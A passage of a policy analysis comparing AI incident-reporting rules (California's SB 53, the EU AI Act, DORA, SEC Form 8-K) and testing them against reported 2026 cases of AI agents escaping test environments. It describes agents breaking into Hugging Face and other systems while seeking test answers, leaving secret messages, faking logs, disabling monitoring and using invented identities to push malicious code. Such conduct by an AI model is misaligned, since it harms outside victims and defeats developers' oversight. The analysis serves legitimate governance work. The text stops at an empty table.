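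The team applied its framework on paper to cases it had picked partly to test the framework's limits. It acknowledges that other assessors might have judged the cases differently, and inconsistencies in its text are some evidence of this. Criterion 2 excludes no domains, yet the team discarded the targeting systems because they were military. Without that exclusion, the incident would have rated level 5 and there would have been six escalations instead of five. The team also writes that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category, but the psychological harm is rated a combined 4 in the results table.

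"Discard" also means only that an incident needs no international response. The Indian police, for example, still had good reason to care about the ricin plot. The results therefore cannot show what share of incidents California or the EU would not hear about.

### Four patterns behind the misses

The more useful findings are about how the laws are worded, and they depend less on how the team scored any one case. The full paper describes three design patterns that cause authorities to miss incidents, and a shorter workshop version adds a fourth.

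Some rules require a report only after confirmed harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only when someone is hurt. The developer may see the copying in its logs, but a death could follow months later in another country, from a copy the developer cannot monitor, and the developer may never connect it with the theft. The theft therefore falls into a coverage gap until someone is hurt, and may go unreported after that because of a detection loss. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest mapping who can observe each stage of an incident to find the types most exposed to this problem. They would escalate before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects.

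Rules that judge each incident alone can also miss harm spread across many incidents. Any one of the Grok images might fall below a threshold that thousands of them together would pass. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a "single incident", so if six attacks each killed ten people, none would exceed the limit of 50 deaths, although the total would be 60. Gomez and colleagues would combine incidents that occur within about 30 days if they share a technical cause, 60 days if they share a pattern of use, and 90 days if different models show the same behaviour. A single developer can reliably check only for a shared technical cause, because the other comparisons need data from its competitors. Even pooled data would not have exposed the Russian influence campaign, which left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found it.

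Incidents are also missed at the classification stage when nobody can quickly test whether they meet the legal definition. The EU definition of a serious incident, for example, includes an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer cannot tell from logs whether that has happened, and a lawyer may need weeks. The proposed remedy is to agree in advance on measurable stand-ins for the legal terms. However, a billion-dollar threshold would exclude an incident that caused $900 million of damage, and a purely numerical rule could miss clear breaches of the law that are hard to quantify.

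The fourth pattern is treating a continuing harm as a discrete event. According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A continuing harm like this has no date from which a reporting deadline could run. If it counts as an incident, it stays one forever and the label stops being informative, but otherwise the authority never hears if it gets worse. At ChatGPT's scale, a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean more than 200,000 extra people a week, with no new event to report.

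Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report unusual increases over an agreed baseline, much as financial regulators watch for fraud losses above a set tolerance. There is no agreed baseline yet, so each company decides for itself what rate is normal. Anthropic studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that users were losing touch with reality or with their own judgement, and found severe forms in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The other company measured something different, so the two companies' figures cannot be compared. Before regulators could set a tolerance, they would need common categories of harm and then continuous monitoring.

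### DORA's numerical tests

European financial firms already work with thresholds that avoid some of these problems. DORA calls them "materiality thresholds", but they measure the effect on clients, services and the firm itself, without asking what an investor would think. An incident must first affect critical services. It then counts as major if it meets two or more of these thresholds:

| Criterion | Threshold |
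|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the financial counterparts involved; more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value; or any client or counterpart that the firm has identified as especially relevant |
| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; actual or likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; or a likely loss of clients that would materially affect the business |
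| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for services that support critical functions |
| Geography | Impact in two or more EU member states |
| Data | Damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000, actual or likely |

DORA's test for major incidents is based mainly on harm, but a successful, malicious and unauthorised entry into a firm's systems is major, and therefore reportable, on its own if it may lead to data losses. The European Commission explains in the preamble that an intrusion can have serious consequences even when nobody yet knows its effects. Had the escaped agent entered a bank's server, the bank might have had to report it, although the regulation does not settle whether an AI agent that is only pursuing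 its assigned task acts "maliciously".

The client test uses both a percentage and a fixed number because either alone would miss some large incidents. A small bank could lose service for all its clients and stay under 100,000, while a chatbot with 700 million weekly users could harm 60 million of them and stay under 10%. A firm that does not know how many clients an incident affected must estimate from comparable periods, so it cannot use missing figures as a reason to delay classification. Media coverage is enough to meet the reputation test, so whether a fault is reportable can depend on whether a journalist noticed it.

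### Adding small incidents together

DORA also requires most firms to check every month for recurring incidents. Minor incidents count together as one major incident if at least two occurred within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and together they meet the normal test. All three conditions must be met, although Gomez and colleagues describe the shared cause and the six-month window as alternatives. The Commission reasons that repeated failures can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk, even when each failure is small.

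Suppose a bank's payment service has two million clients and uses an AI agent to process refunds. Because of one flaw in the underlying model, the agent sometimes charges clients a second time instead of refunding them. This happens three times in five months. Each episode brings repeated complaints and so meets the reputation threshold, but none meets any other threshold by itself.

| Episode | Clients affected | Cost | Thresholds met | Major? |
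|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45,000 | €40,000 | Reputation | No |
| March | 38,000 | €35,000 | Reputation | No |
| May | 30,000 | €30,000 | Reputation | No |
| January and March together | 83,000 | €75,000 | Reputation | No |
| All three together | 113,000 | €105,000 | Reputation, cost, clients | Yes |

The bank has nothing to report until May, when the three small faults together count as one major incident. If some clients were affected twice, the number of distinct clients might fall below 100,000, but the reputational impact and cost would still be enough to make the incident major. Timing matters more. If the third fault had occurred in August, the January fault would probably have fallen outside the six-month window, and the remaining two would have cost only €65,000, which is below the cost threshold.

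If the three episodes happened at three different banks using the same model, each bank would have had one minor incident with no recurrence, and none would have to report. The model's developer may be the only company able to see the connection, but DORA's reporting duty falls on financial firms. A version for frontier developers would need to combine incidents across a model's customers, and the authority would have to look for similar incidents at different developers.

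Adding up harm across incidents also misses those that cause none. Five harmless break-ins still add up to no harm, even if the fifth shows that the developer cannot contain its agents. A rule has to count the incidents themselves to catch this, which requires reports of near misses.

### Whether near misses should be mandatory

Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires developers to report near misses as a separate class. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must consider near misses in their risk assessments, but information about them reaches the AI Office only in other documents, such as serious incident reports.

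In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels are generally better than mandatory reporting for near misses, false positives and other early warnings. It says broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing such warnings, and could produce so many reports that the few needing action are missed. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, instead recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses.

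CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended mandatory reporting for a defined class of incidents, alongside voluntary and public reporting. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes an advocate of a federal incident database who would make reports mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses. This division between mandatory and voluntary reporting is close to the Forum's.

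The Forum's worry about discouraging companies from sharing information voluntarily is plausible. A company that tells its rivals about a near miss creates a record that it knew about the event, which is evidence of a breach if the event was reportable and the company did not report it. A company that has already filed a report has much less to fear from telling its peers. The danger is greatest for borderline events, where staff decide in good faith that no report is due and then hesitate to discuss the event with anyone. The brief cites no case in which a reporting mandate reduced voluntary sharing, so the size of the effect is unknown.

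The amount of sharing that could be lost is also hard to judge. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reports that this led to concrete safety improvements in the first year but gives no figures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of implementation and use as unclear. The pilot involves six companies, and the Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments. A warning from one company could help the other five fix a flaw, but regulators and frontier developers outside the group may never receive it.

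GovAI begins its argument with the AI agents that broke out of test environments in 2026. The public learned of these incidents from researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators. California officials said that one of them, the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already used this breach to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements. The breach is good evidence that California's threshold is in the wrong place for this kind of event, but weaker evidence against voluntary disclosure, since some of the news came from the developers. We also can't tell from the incidents that became public how many others went undisclosed.

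A calculation with invented numbers helps test the Forum's point about volume. Suppose six developers each record 20 attempts a week by agents to leave their test environments, and the law makes every attempt reportable. The authority receives 6,240 reports a year. Its five analysts each read one report a day for 220 days, or 1,100 in total. If they cannot tell which reports matter before reading them, they read about 18% of the reports and find about 18% of the important ones. A narrower rule that captured only half of the important near misses, but produced no more than 1,100 reports, would let them find 50%, so the authority would learn more than under the broader duty.

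This result depends on analysts picking reports at random. If the form had a field for the outside systems the agent had reached, analysts could sort the reports in an afternoon. Unread reports also have some value, because someone investigating a serious incident can search them for earlier failures with the same cause. The volume of reports is therefore a good reason to define near misses narrowly and design the form well, but not to keep all near-miss reporting voluntary.

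Criterion 8 in Gomez and colleagues' framework is one narrow definition, covering only near misses that would have caused severe harm and could recur elsewhere. It is hard to apply. Whether the agent's break-in could have caused severe harm depends on what else was on the server, which the developer may never find out. A list of named events would be simpler. It might include an agent's unauthorised entry into an outside system and any removal of model weights from the developer's control, whether or not either caused injury. Blocked attempts and false alarms could still be reported voluntarily. Such a list would meet the Forum's demand for definitions precise enough to apply consistently, but would not address its concern about liability. It would also omit kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet, for which the Forum's case for voluntary sharing is much stronger.

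## Investor materiality as a trigger for disclosure

Companies whose shares trade on US stock markets already have to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of finding that it is material to investors. This test is separate from the public-harm thresholds in the AI laws. Companies' behavior since 2023 therefore offers some evidence of how a short reporting window works when the company controls its start. One group of researchers wants to extend the materiality test to AI incidents.

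### The reasonable investor

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important. Such a fact would significantly change the "total mix" of information available to investors. For uncertain events, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) requires weighing probability against magnitude. A 10% chance of losing half the business can therefore be material, even though the certain loss of a minor customer usually is not.

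No fixed percentage separates material losses from immaterial ones. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) wrote its rule on cyber incidents, some commenters asked for a numerical trigger, such as a share of revenue. The SEC refused because serious damage to a company's reputation may be hard to quantify. Companies must also consider their competitiveness, customer relations and the prospect of lawsuits or investigations, and should resolve doubts in favour of investors.

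Suppose an AI agent that a developer is testing gets into the control system of a town's water supply and changes the chemical dosing. Three people die and hundreds fall ill. The developer expects to pay $400 million in compensation and legal costs, and sees a 20% chance that regulators will make it withdraw a product worth $2 billion. (These figures are invented.) Its expected loss is:

$400 million + 20% × $2 billion = $800 million

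If the stock market values the developer at $8 billion, the expected loss of $800 million is 10% of its value, and any investor would want to know about it. At a valuation of $3 trillion, the same loss is about 0.03%. The SEC cites a study in which companies' shares fell by an average of 0.84%, relative to similar shares, in the three days after they announced a cyberattack. A fall of that size would cost the larger company about $25 billion, roughly thirty times its expected loss from the poisoned water. On these numbers, the same fatal poisoning is material at the small company and immaterial at the large one.

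The larger company might still find the event material, since three deaths could cause enough public anger to threaten its business. But the deaths count only through their effect on the company, which also depends on whether anyone connects it with the water supply. Managers who expect the company's role to stay hidden may therefore underestimate the effect. California's law, by contrast, would require a report from either company if the agent ran on a frontier model and the deaths resulted from the developer's loss of control.

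The test also covers events that a safety authority doesn't need to hear about. If a burst pipe in a data centre takes down a developer's main service for a week, investors will care a great deal, even if nobody is hurt.

### From discovery to filing

Public companies use Form 8-K to announce significant events between their regular financial reports. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has required them to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, with a later start for smaller companies. The process has five steps:

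1. An unauthorised event, or a series of related ones, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's information systems or the data in them. Outside systems that the company uses can count too.
2. The company discovers the incident. It must then decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay".
3. The company finds that the incident is material, which starts the clock.
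4. Within four business days, it files a public report on the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and on its actual or likely impact on the company. It can leave out technical details that would hamper its response.
5. If some of the required information was missing, the company files an amendment within four business days of obtaining it.

The first step might exclude the water-supply case. The agent endangered the utility's systems, but the definition concerns the filing company's systems. Unless the escape also compromised the developer's own systems or data, the developer could argue that it had no cybersecurity incident to assess.

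The SEC sets no fixed limit on how long a company can take after discovering an incident to decide whether it is material. It first proposed that companies decide "as soon as reasonably practicable", then softened the wording after commenters objected that this would force premature conclusions. Its examples of unreasonable delay include putting off a board committee's meeting on the question and extending internal assessment deadlines to postpone disclosure. A company that knows intruders have reached its most valuable systems may know enough to decide before it has all the facts.

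These examples would cover deliberate stalling. They are less effective against an investigation that is merely slow, because the SEC accepts following normal internal practices as enough to show good faith. A company that follows its normal six-week process is in a better position than one that usually takes a week but this time took three.

In the table below, a company discovers an incident on a Monday, day 0. There are no public holidays.

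| Case | Finding of materiality | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Quick finding | Friday, day 4 | Thursday, day 10 |
| Slow finding | Friday, day 39 | Thursday, day 45 |
| Slow finding, with a window of two business days | Friday, day 39 | Tuesday, day 43 |
| Slow finding, with the longest standard national-security delay | Friday, day 39 | Day 165 |

The slow company's report would arrive two days earlier if the window were halved, and 35 days earlier if the company determined materiality quickly. New York's reasonable-belief trigger leaves less room to delay that determination.

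The last row applies if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The company can then wait up to 30 days, and up to another 30 if the risk persists. In extraordinary circumstances it can wait up to a final 60 days, but only on national-security grounds. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC. Form 8-K is public, so an early filing could alert attackers to a weakness the company has not yet fixed. Rules that keep reports confidential have less need for such a provision.

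SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five banking and securities trade groups, calls the delay procedure too narrow and complex. Officials have to judge the danger within four business days, from preliminary information, while the company is still dealing with the attack. The groups want the SEC to abolish Item 1.05, so they have reason to stress its burdens. But judging the danger would be at least as hard for an AI incident that few officials have the expertise to assess.

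The SEC also considered whether the rule would stop companies from warning each other. The Frontier Model Forum has the same worry about mandatory near-miss reports. The SEC answered that a company can alert its peers and the government immediately after discovering an incident, and that doing so does not in itself mean the company has found the incident material. An AI law could easily include a similar statement, which would remove part of the Forum's objection.

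The SEC's rule is vaguer about repeated small incidents than DORA, the EU's rulebook for financial firms. The SEC dropped a proposed requirement to disclose incidents that become material only in combination, and instead relied on the phrase "series of related unauthorized occurrences". SIFMA complains that companies cannot tell whether this means attacks by one group, attacks by one method or incidents spread over a year.

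### What companies did with Item 1.05

The SEC's baseline comes from the research firm Audit Analytics, which found that in 2021 companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and another 80 days (median 56) to disclose it. These figures don't show when each company decided that its breach was material, so they cannot separate slow decisions from slow filing. The SEC also counted 35 reports of material cyber incidents among the 71,505 Form 8-K filings of 2022, when the form had no dedicated item for such incidents. Some companies that used the form to report an incident that year described it as immaterial or did not say whether it was material.

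After Item 1.05 took effect, the first visible problem was over-reporting. According to SIFMA, some companies filed before finishing their materiality analysis, or filed while saying they expected no material impact, because they feared the SEC would second-guess them. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, clarified that Item 1.05 was only for material incidents and that using it for others could confuse investors. Companies can disclose other incidents voluntarily under Item 8.01, a general heading with no fixed deadline.

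Companies seem to have followed this advice. By SIFMA's count, they made about 50 cyber-related filings under Item 8.01 after the clarification, and filings under Item 1.05 fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025. The letter does not give the underlying yearly totals or the number of filings that described an incident as immaterial. The trade groups conclude that companies will disclose incidents without a special item, but these figures are not enough to establish that. A company that moves its notice from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01 is still reporting, but under an item that lets it choose when to file. The figures also do not show how many material incidents companies never disclosed.

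At least some companies that were unsure about an incident filed early and filed too much, which counts against the simple claim that short deadlines make companies stay silent. The companies most likely to stay silent are those that never determined an incident was material, so the four-day deadline never started for them.

The rule's legal protections may also discourage reporting. The SEC added Item 1.05 to a limited safe harbour, so failing to file on time does not in itself count as securities fraud, although the SEC can still penalise the missed filing. The safe harbour does not cover false statements in a filed report. SIFMA adds that if an early report turns out to be wrong, shareholders' lawyers can use it against the company and insurers can use it to deny cover. It also describes criminals who threatened to report their victims to the SEC unless the victims paid a ransom.

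Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, are much more favourable, judging that the rule, combined with strong enforcement, seems to have worked and that companies now disclose cyber incidents far more promptly and comparably. They may be right, but they give no figures for the time from discovery to disclosure. A good test would repeat the 2021 measurement on later filings and count the days before and after each finding separately.

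Enforcement has weakened since the SEC adopted the rule. In October 2024 the SEC brought proceedings against customers of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to enter clients' networks. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda objected that the agency should treat attacked companies as crime victims. The SEC ended its case against SolarWinds itself in November 2025, according to the website *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update*. The hack was discovered in 2020, three years before Item 1.05 took effect, so these cases did not test how long a company may take to decide whether an incident is material.

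Item 1.05 was still in force in April 2026, but it has powerful opponents. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) reports that members of Congress criticized the rules' ambiguity and tight timelines, and that the same trade groups petitioned in May 2025 to abolish the item. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, opened a wider review of the SEC's disclosure rules, aiming to stop compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) reproduces a proposal that followed in November and deals with executive pay.

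### An AI item for Form 8-K

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to adopt an AI rule with the same structure as its cyber rule. A new item on Form 8-K would cover AI incidents with a material effect on a company's operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. A change to a model would trigger a filing only if it had such an effect.

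A standing section in the annual report (Form 10-K) would describe how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how it tests its systems and which outside suppliers it depends on. Companies would tag the main elements in a machine-readable format so analysts could compare them. In the meantime, the SEC could publish guidance on how its existing rules apply to AI.

The team collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025, to show that current disclosure falls short. Most concerned commercial agreements, financial results or other business news, and few dealt with safety. A language model classified 4,952 filings as positive in tone, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. The companies with the greatest influence on AI made few of the filings, with 14 from Amazon, 12 from Meta and 10 from Microsoft.

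The evidence for a gap is suggestive. Companies use Form 8-K to announce contracts and results, so we would expect a large share of good news even if no company had hidden an incident. The low numbers for the biggest companies are stronger evidence, because they fit the water-supply example, in which a very large company can absorb a serious event without its becoming material. This also explains why the team relies so heavily on annual reports, which a company must file whether or not any single event was large enough to disclose.

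*Quality over Quantity* (Social Science Research Council, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, first argued that which events companies disclose, and in how much detail, matters more than how many reports they publish. It was responding to President Trump's suggestion that companies report their results twice a year instead of every quarter. Reports tied to the calendar encourage companies to plan around reporting dates and can delay important news until the next one. If quarterly reports disappear, Strauss and colleagues want stronger disclosure of individual events in exchange.

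Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* describes a proposal to let companies file half-yearly reports, which would be due 40 or 45 days after the period ends. If a company disclosed a 2 January incident only in its regular reports, investors might not learn of it until mid-August, about three months later than under quarterly reporting.

For safety reporting, the most useful part of the proposal may be its internal warning signs. A company would watch for statistically significant changes in measures such as the rate of harmful outputs or of successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. If a change was large, the company would review whether it had to make a filing. Such checks could help a developer notice a gradual harm with no clear starting date, and the person who sees the numbers would not have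 to decide alone whether they amount to an incident.

The SEC seems unlikely to adopt the AI item soon. SIFMA notes that in December 2025 Atkins declined to require specific AI risk disclosures, arguing that existing rules already cover anything material. Strauss and colleagues quote the view that companies should treat more things as material than they do now, but the SEC under Atkins is trying to reduce disclosure.

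### Frontier developers and their investors

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are public companies, so they must follow Item 1.05. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025. Private companies do not file Form 8-K, although the SEC's anti-fraud rules still apply to them. A developer preparing to list its shares must describe its material risks to prospective investors, and the duty to report individual events begins once it is public.

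The JOBS Act of 2012 made it easier for large companies to stay private. It raised the threshold for registering with the SEC from 500 shareholders to either 2,000 in total or 500 who do not meet the income or wealth tests for "accredited" investors. Employees who receive shares as pay do not count, and a vehicle that pools many people's investments counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind such vehicles, and would require companies to register once they had raised, for example, $1 billion privately. Unless the rules change in a similar way or the companies choose to list, their proposed AI disclosure item would not cover two of the most important frontier developers.

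Disclosure by listed investors does not make up for the lack of disclosure by unlisted developers. Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI and Amazon holds one in Anthropic, but each investor is far larger than the developer and would have to disclose an incident there only if it was important to the investor's own shareholders. A developer that went public at a very high valuation would also have a high threshold for materiality, so listing would not remove the problem of scale.

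Merken and Scarcella (2026) point out in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behaviour in testing if it involves no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors. Weighing probability against magnitude could in principle make some of these cases material to investors. But if an agent's escape revealed a 1% chance of a later disaster that would cost a $3 trillion company $300 billion, the expected loss would be $3 billion, only 0.1% of the company's value.

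The calculation also leaves out most of the harm from the worst outcomes. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so this company would count a disaster that cost the public $10 trillion as a loss of at most $3 trillion. A 0.01% chance of that disaster is an expected loss of $1 billion for the public but at most $300 million for shareholders. The gap widens as the possible disaster grows, so investor materiality is least reliable for the catastrophic risks that led states to regulate frontier developers.

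The SEC describes Item 1.05 as "focused on the needs of investors, rather than the needs of regulatory agencies" or of the people affected. In its economic analysis, it also notes that companies deciding whether to disclose an incident may ignore the consequences for everyone else, and so disclose too little. A mandatory rule corrects this for incidents that are material to the company, but harm to outsiders counts toward materiality only to the extent that it matters to investors.

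Investor disclosure has one advantage over the confidential reports that states will receive. Each Form 8-K is public and dated, so a rival developer or a journalist can learn of an incident within days and later check what the company disclosed. A material incident at a listed developer could therefore become public long before it appeared in a state's anonymised annual summary.

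## The AI agent incidents of 2026 tested against the rules

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents are the first serious test of the reporting rules, because SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models already applied. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. California officials concluded that the best-known case fell below the state's reporting threshold, and most of the others probably did too.

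### What happened, and who knew when

The best-known case began with a cybersecurity test at OpenAI that used several models, mainly an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, including roughly two and a half days of activity inside its systems. Its investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

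Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents were responsible and announced this the next day. But the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Their report therefore can't settle what OpenAI knew in May and June, which matters for any deadline that runs from discovery.

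The table lists the main cases. "By" marks the latest possible date.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Victim or authority told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself; OpenAI notified EU authorities | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agents at the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September (Australian government) | By 16 November |
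| OpenAI agents at a German website | May | Unclear | Unclear | 4 September, from Reuters |
| OpenAI agent at an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes (alleged) | Unclear | By 25 September, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents able to disable monitoring | Unclear | By early October | No known outside victim | Early October, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic agents at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July, from Anthropic |
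| Google's case | May | By September | Unclear | By September, when Google confirmed it |
| Meta agents at outside organisations | Unclear | By about the end of July | Unclear | About the end of July, from Meta |

Anthropic's models reached real systems during hacking exercises, although they had been told they had no internet access. Lemieux and Abouzeid write that in one incident a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. They count four Anthropic incidents, including one the company disclosed after July.

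An evaluator may see an incident before the developer does, but SB 53 does not require evaluators to report. Between 25 and 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested agents built on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, and deliberately gave them internet access. The institute was the first to see the agents take unsanctioned actions, 19 of them in 10 of 122 runs. The agents invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the attempt did no harm only because the volunteer refused.

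The list is incomplete. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleged that the company had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public while telling investigators about more than 80. If both counts use the same definition, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. The ratio is not a reporting rate, because SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of these incidents and the larger count leaves out any that OpenAI failed to notice.

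Bonta's examples include incidents at the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, he describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

### California's finding on Hugging Face

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state legislative committee hearing on the attack that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is the only official classification of any case in the table. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

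The finding is easy to follow for three of the four types of critical safety incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured. Nobody was hurt through the theft of model weights either, and access to five datasets is far below the threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

The fourth type, deception of the developer, is harder to rule out. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique for getting round a developer's monitoring. SB 53 makes an exception for evaluations designed to provoke this kind of deception, whereas OpenAI's test measured skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mission Local describes the exception more broadly, as excluding any incident inside an evaluation. The behaviour must also have shown "materially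 increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", but a lawyer could reasonably argue that breaking in to get test answers falls short of that standard.

Snow gave his answer on 10 August, before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed accounts in late August. He may have had confidential information, but the evidence about the logs was not yet public. The office's September comment to Mission Local gives no sign that it had changed its view. If the office had decided that the deception clause applied and that OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August.

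The gap in the law is partly deliberate. Before the bill passed, legislators limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Within a year of the law taking effect, California had a serious incident that injured nobody.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and outsiders cannot check compliance because the reports are confidential.

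Bonta's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law through inadequate security and monitoring of its tests, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These claims do not depend on the reporting clause. Bonta seeks court-ordered changes and $2,500 from each defendant per proven violation, far below SB 53's maximum penalty.

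Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, adds that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. Both sides have evidence, since OpenAI published far more than SB 53 required but also set the limits of the outside investigation. A reporting duty would have required OpenAI to give the state a statement, which the state could have checked against those reports.

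### The other cases under the laws as they stood

Apart from the row on Hugging Face, this table applies the text of SB 53 to the known facts. No authority has endorsed these readings.

| Case | Closest type in SB 53 | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Loss of control, or deception of the developer | Below the threshold | Official |
| Medicare portal | Loss of control | Not reportable unless someone was hurt | Reading of the text |
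| German website | Loss of control | Not reportable unless someone was hurt | Reading of the text |
| Outside chatbot | Loss of control | Not reportable, and the model may not yet have been a frontier model | Reading of the text |
| Disabled monitoring | Deception of the developer | Possibly reportable | Reading of the text |
| Anthropic, Google and Meta | Loss of control | Not reportable unless someone was hurt | Reading of the text |

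Mission Local reaches the same conclusion about Anthropic, Meta and the German website, but that is a newspaper's judgement.

The strongest candidate for a mandatory report got much less attention than the attack on Hugging Face. In early October OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were working for the company, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. It is unclear whether the agents used deception or simply switched something off, and whether their actions materially raised catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have filed a report with the state. The state's first annual summary might show that it received a report about deception, but probably won't identify who filed it.

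If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, they would probably have excluded the same cases. If officials in those states had accepted the deception argument for Hugging Face and counted from 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July, twelve days before California's deadline.

GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. A company can notify out of caution or courtesy, so the notice is not an official finding that the breach was a serious incident. The Act's definition requires serious harm or a breach of certain rights, and five test-related datasets are weak evidence of either. A signatory to the Code of Practice that treated the event as a serious cybersecurity breach would have had five days to report it after learning of its model's involvement, so its deadline would have been 25 July. GovAI criticizes the EU rules for requiring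 neither an independent investigation afterwards nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

The German website is the other case with an obvious European connection. Whether its hijacking was serious depends mostly on the damage, and little is known about that. The Medicare case is serious in the ordinary sense, but the rights covered by the EU definition are those under EU law, and the portal mostly handles the records of people in Australia.

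Other American disclosure laws do little to fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella point out that all 50 states require notice when certain kinds of personal information are exposed, which could apply to some agent break-ins but probably not to datasets for a hacking test. The SEC's cyber rule applies to the filing company's own systems. TheWrap reports an allegation that some agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. If OpenAI had been a listed company, that event would have met the rule's first condition more easily than the attack on Hugging Face.

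### Where the time went

The delay before anyone hears of an incident is the time it takes to detect that something happened, attribute it to a particular developer's model, and tell someone outside. Only three of the cases have enough dates to estimate roughly how long each step took.

| Case | Detect | Attribute | Tell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
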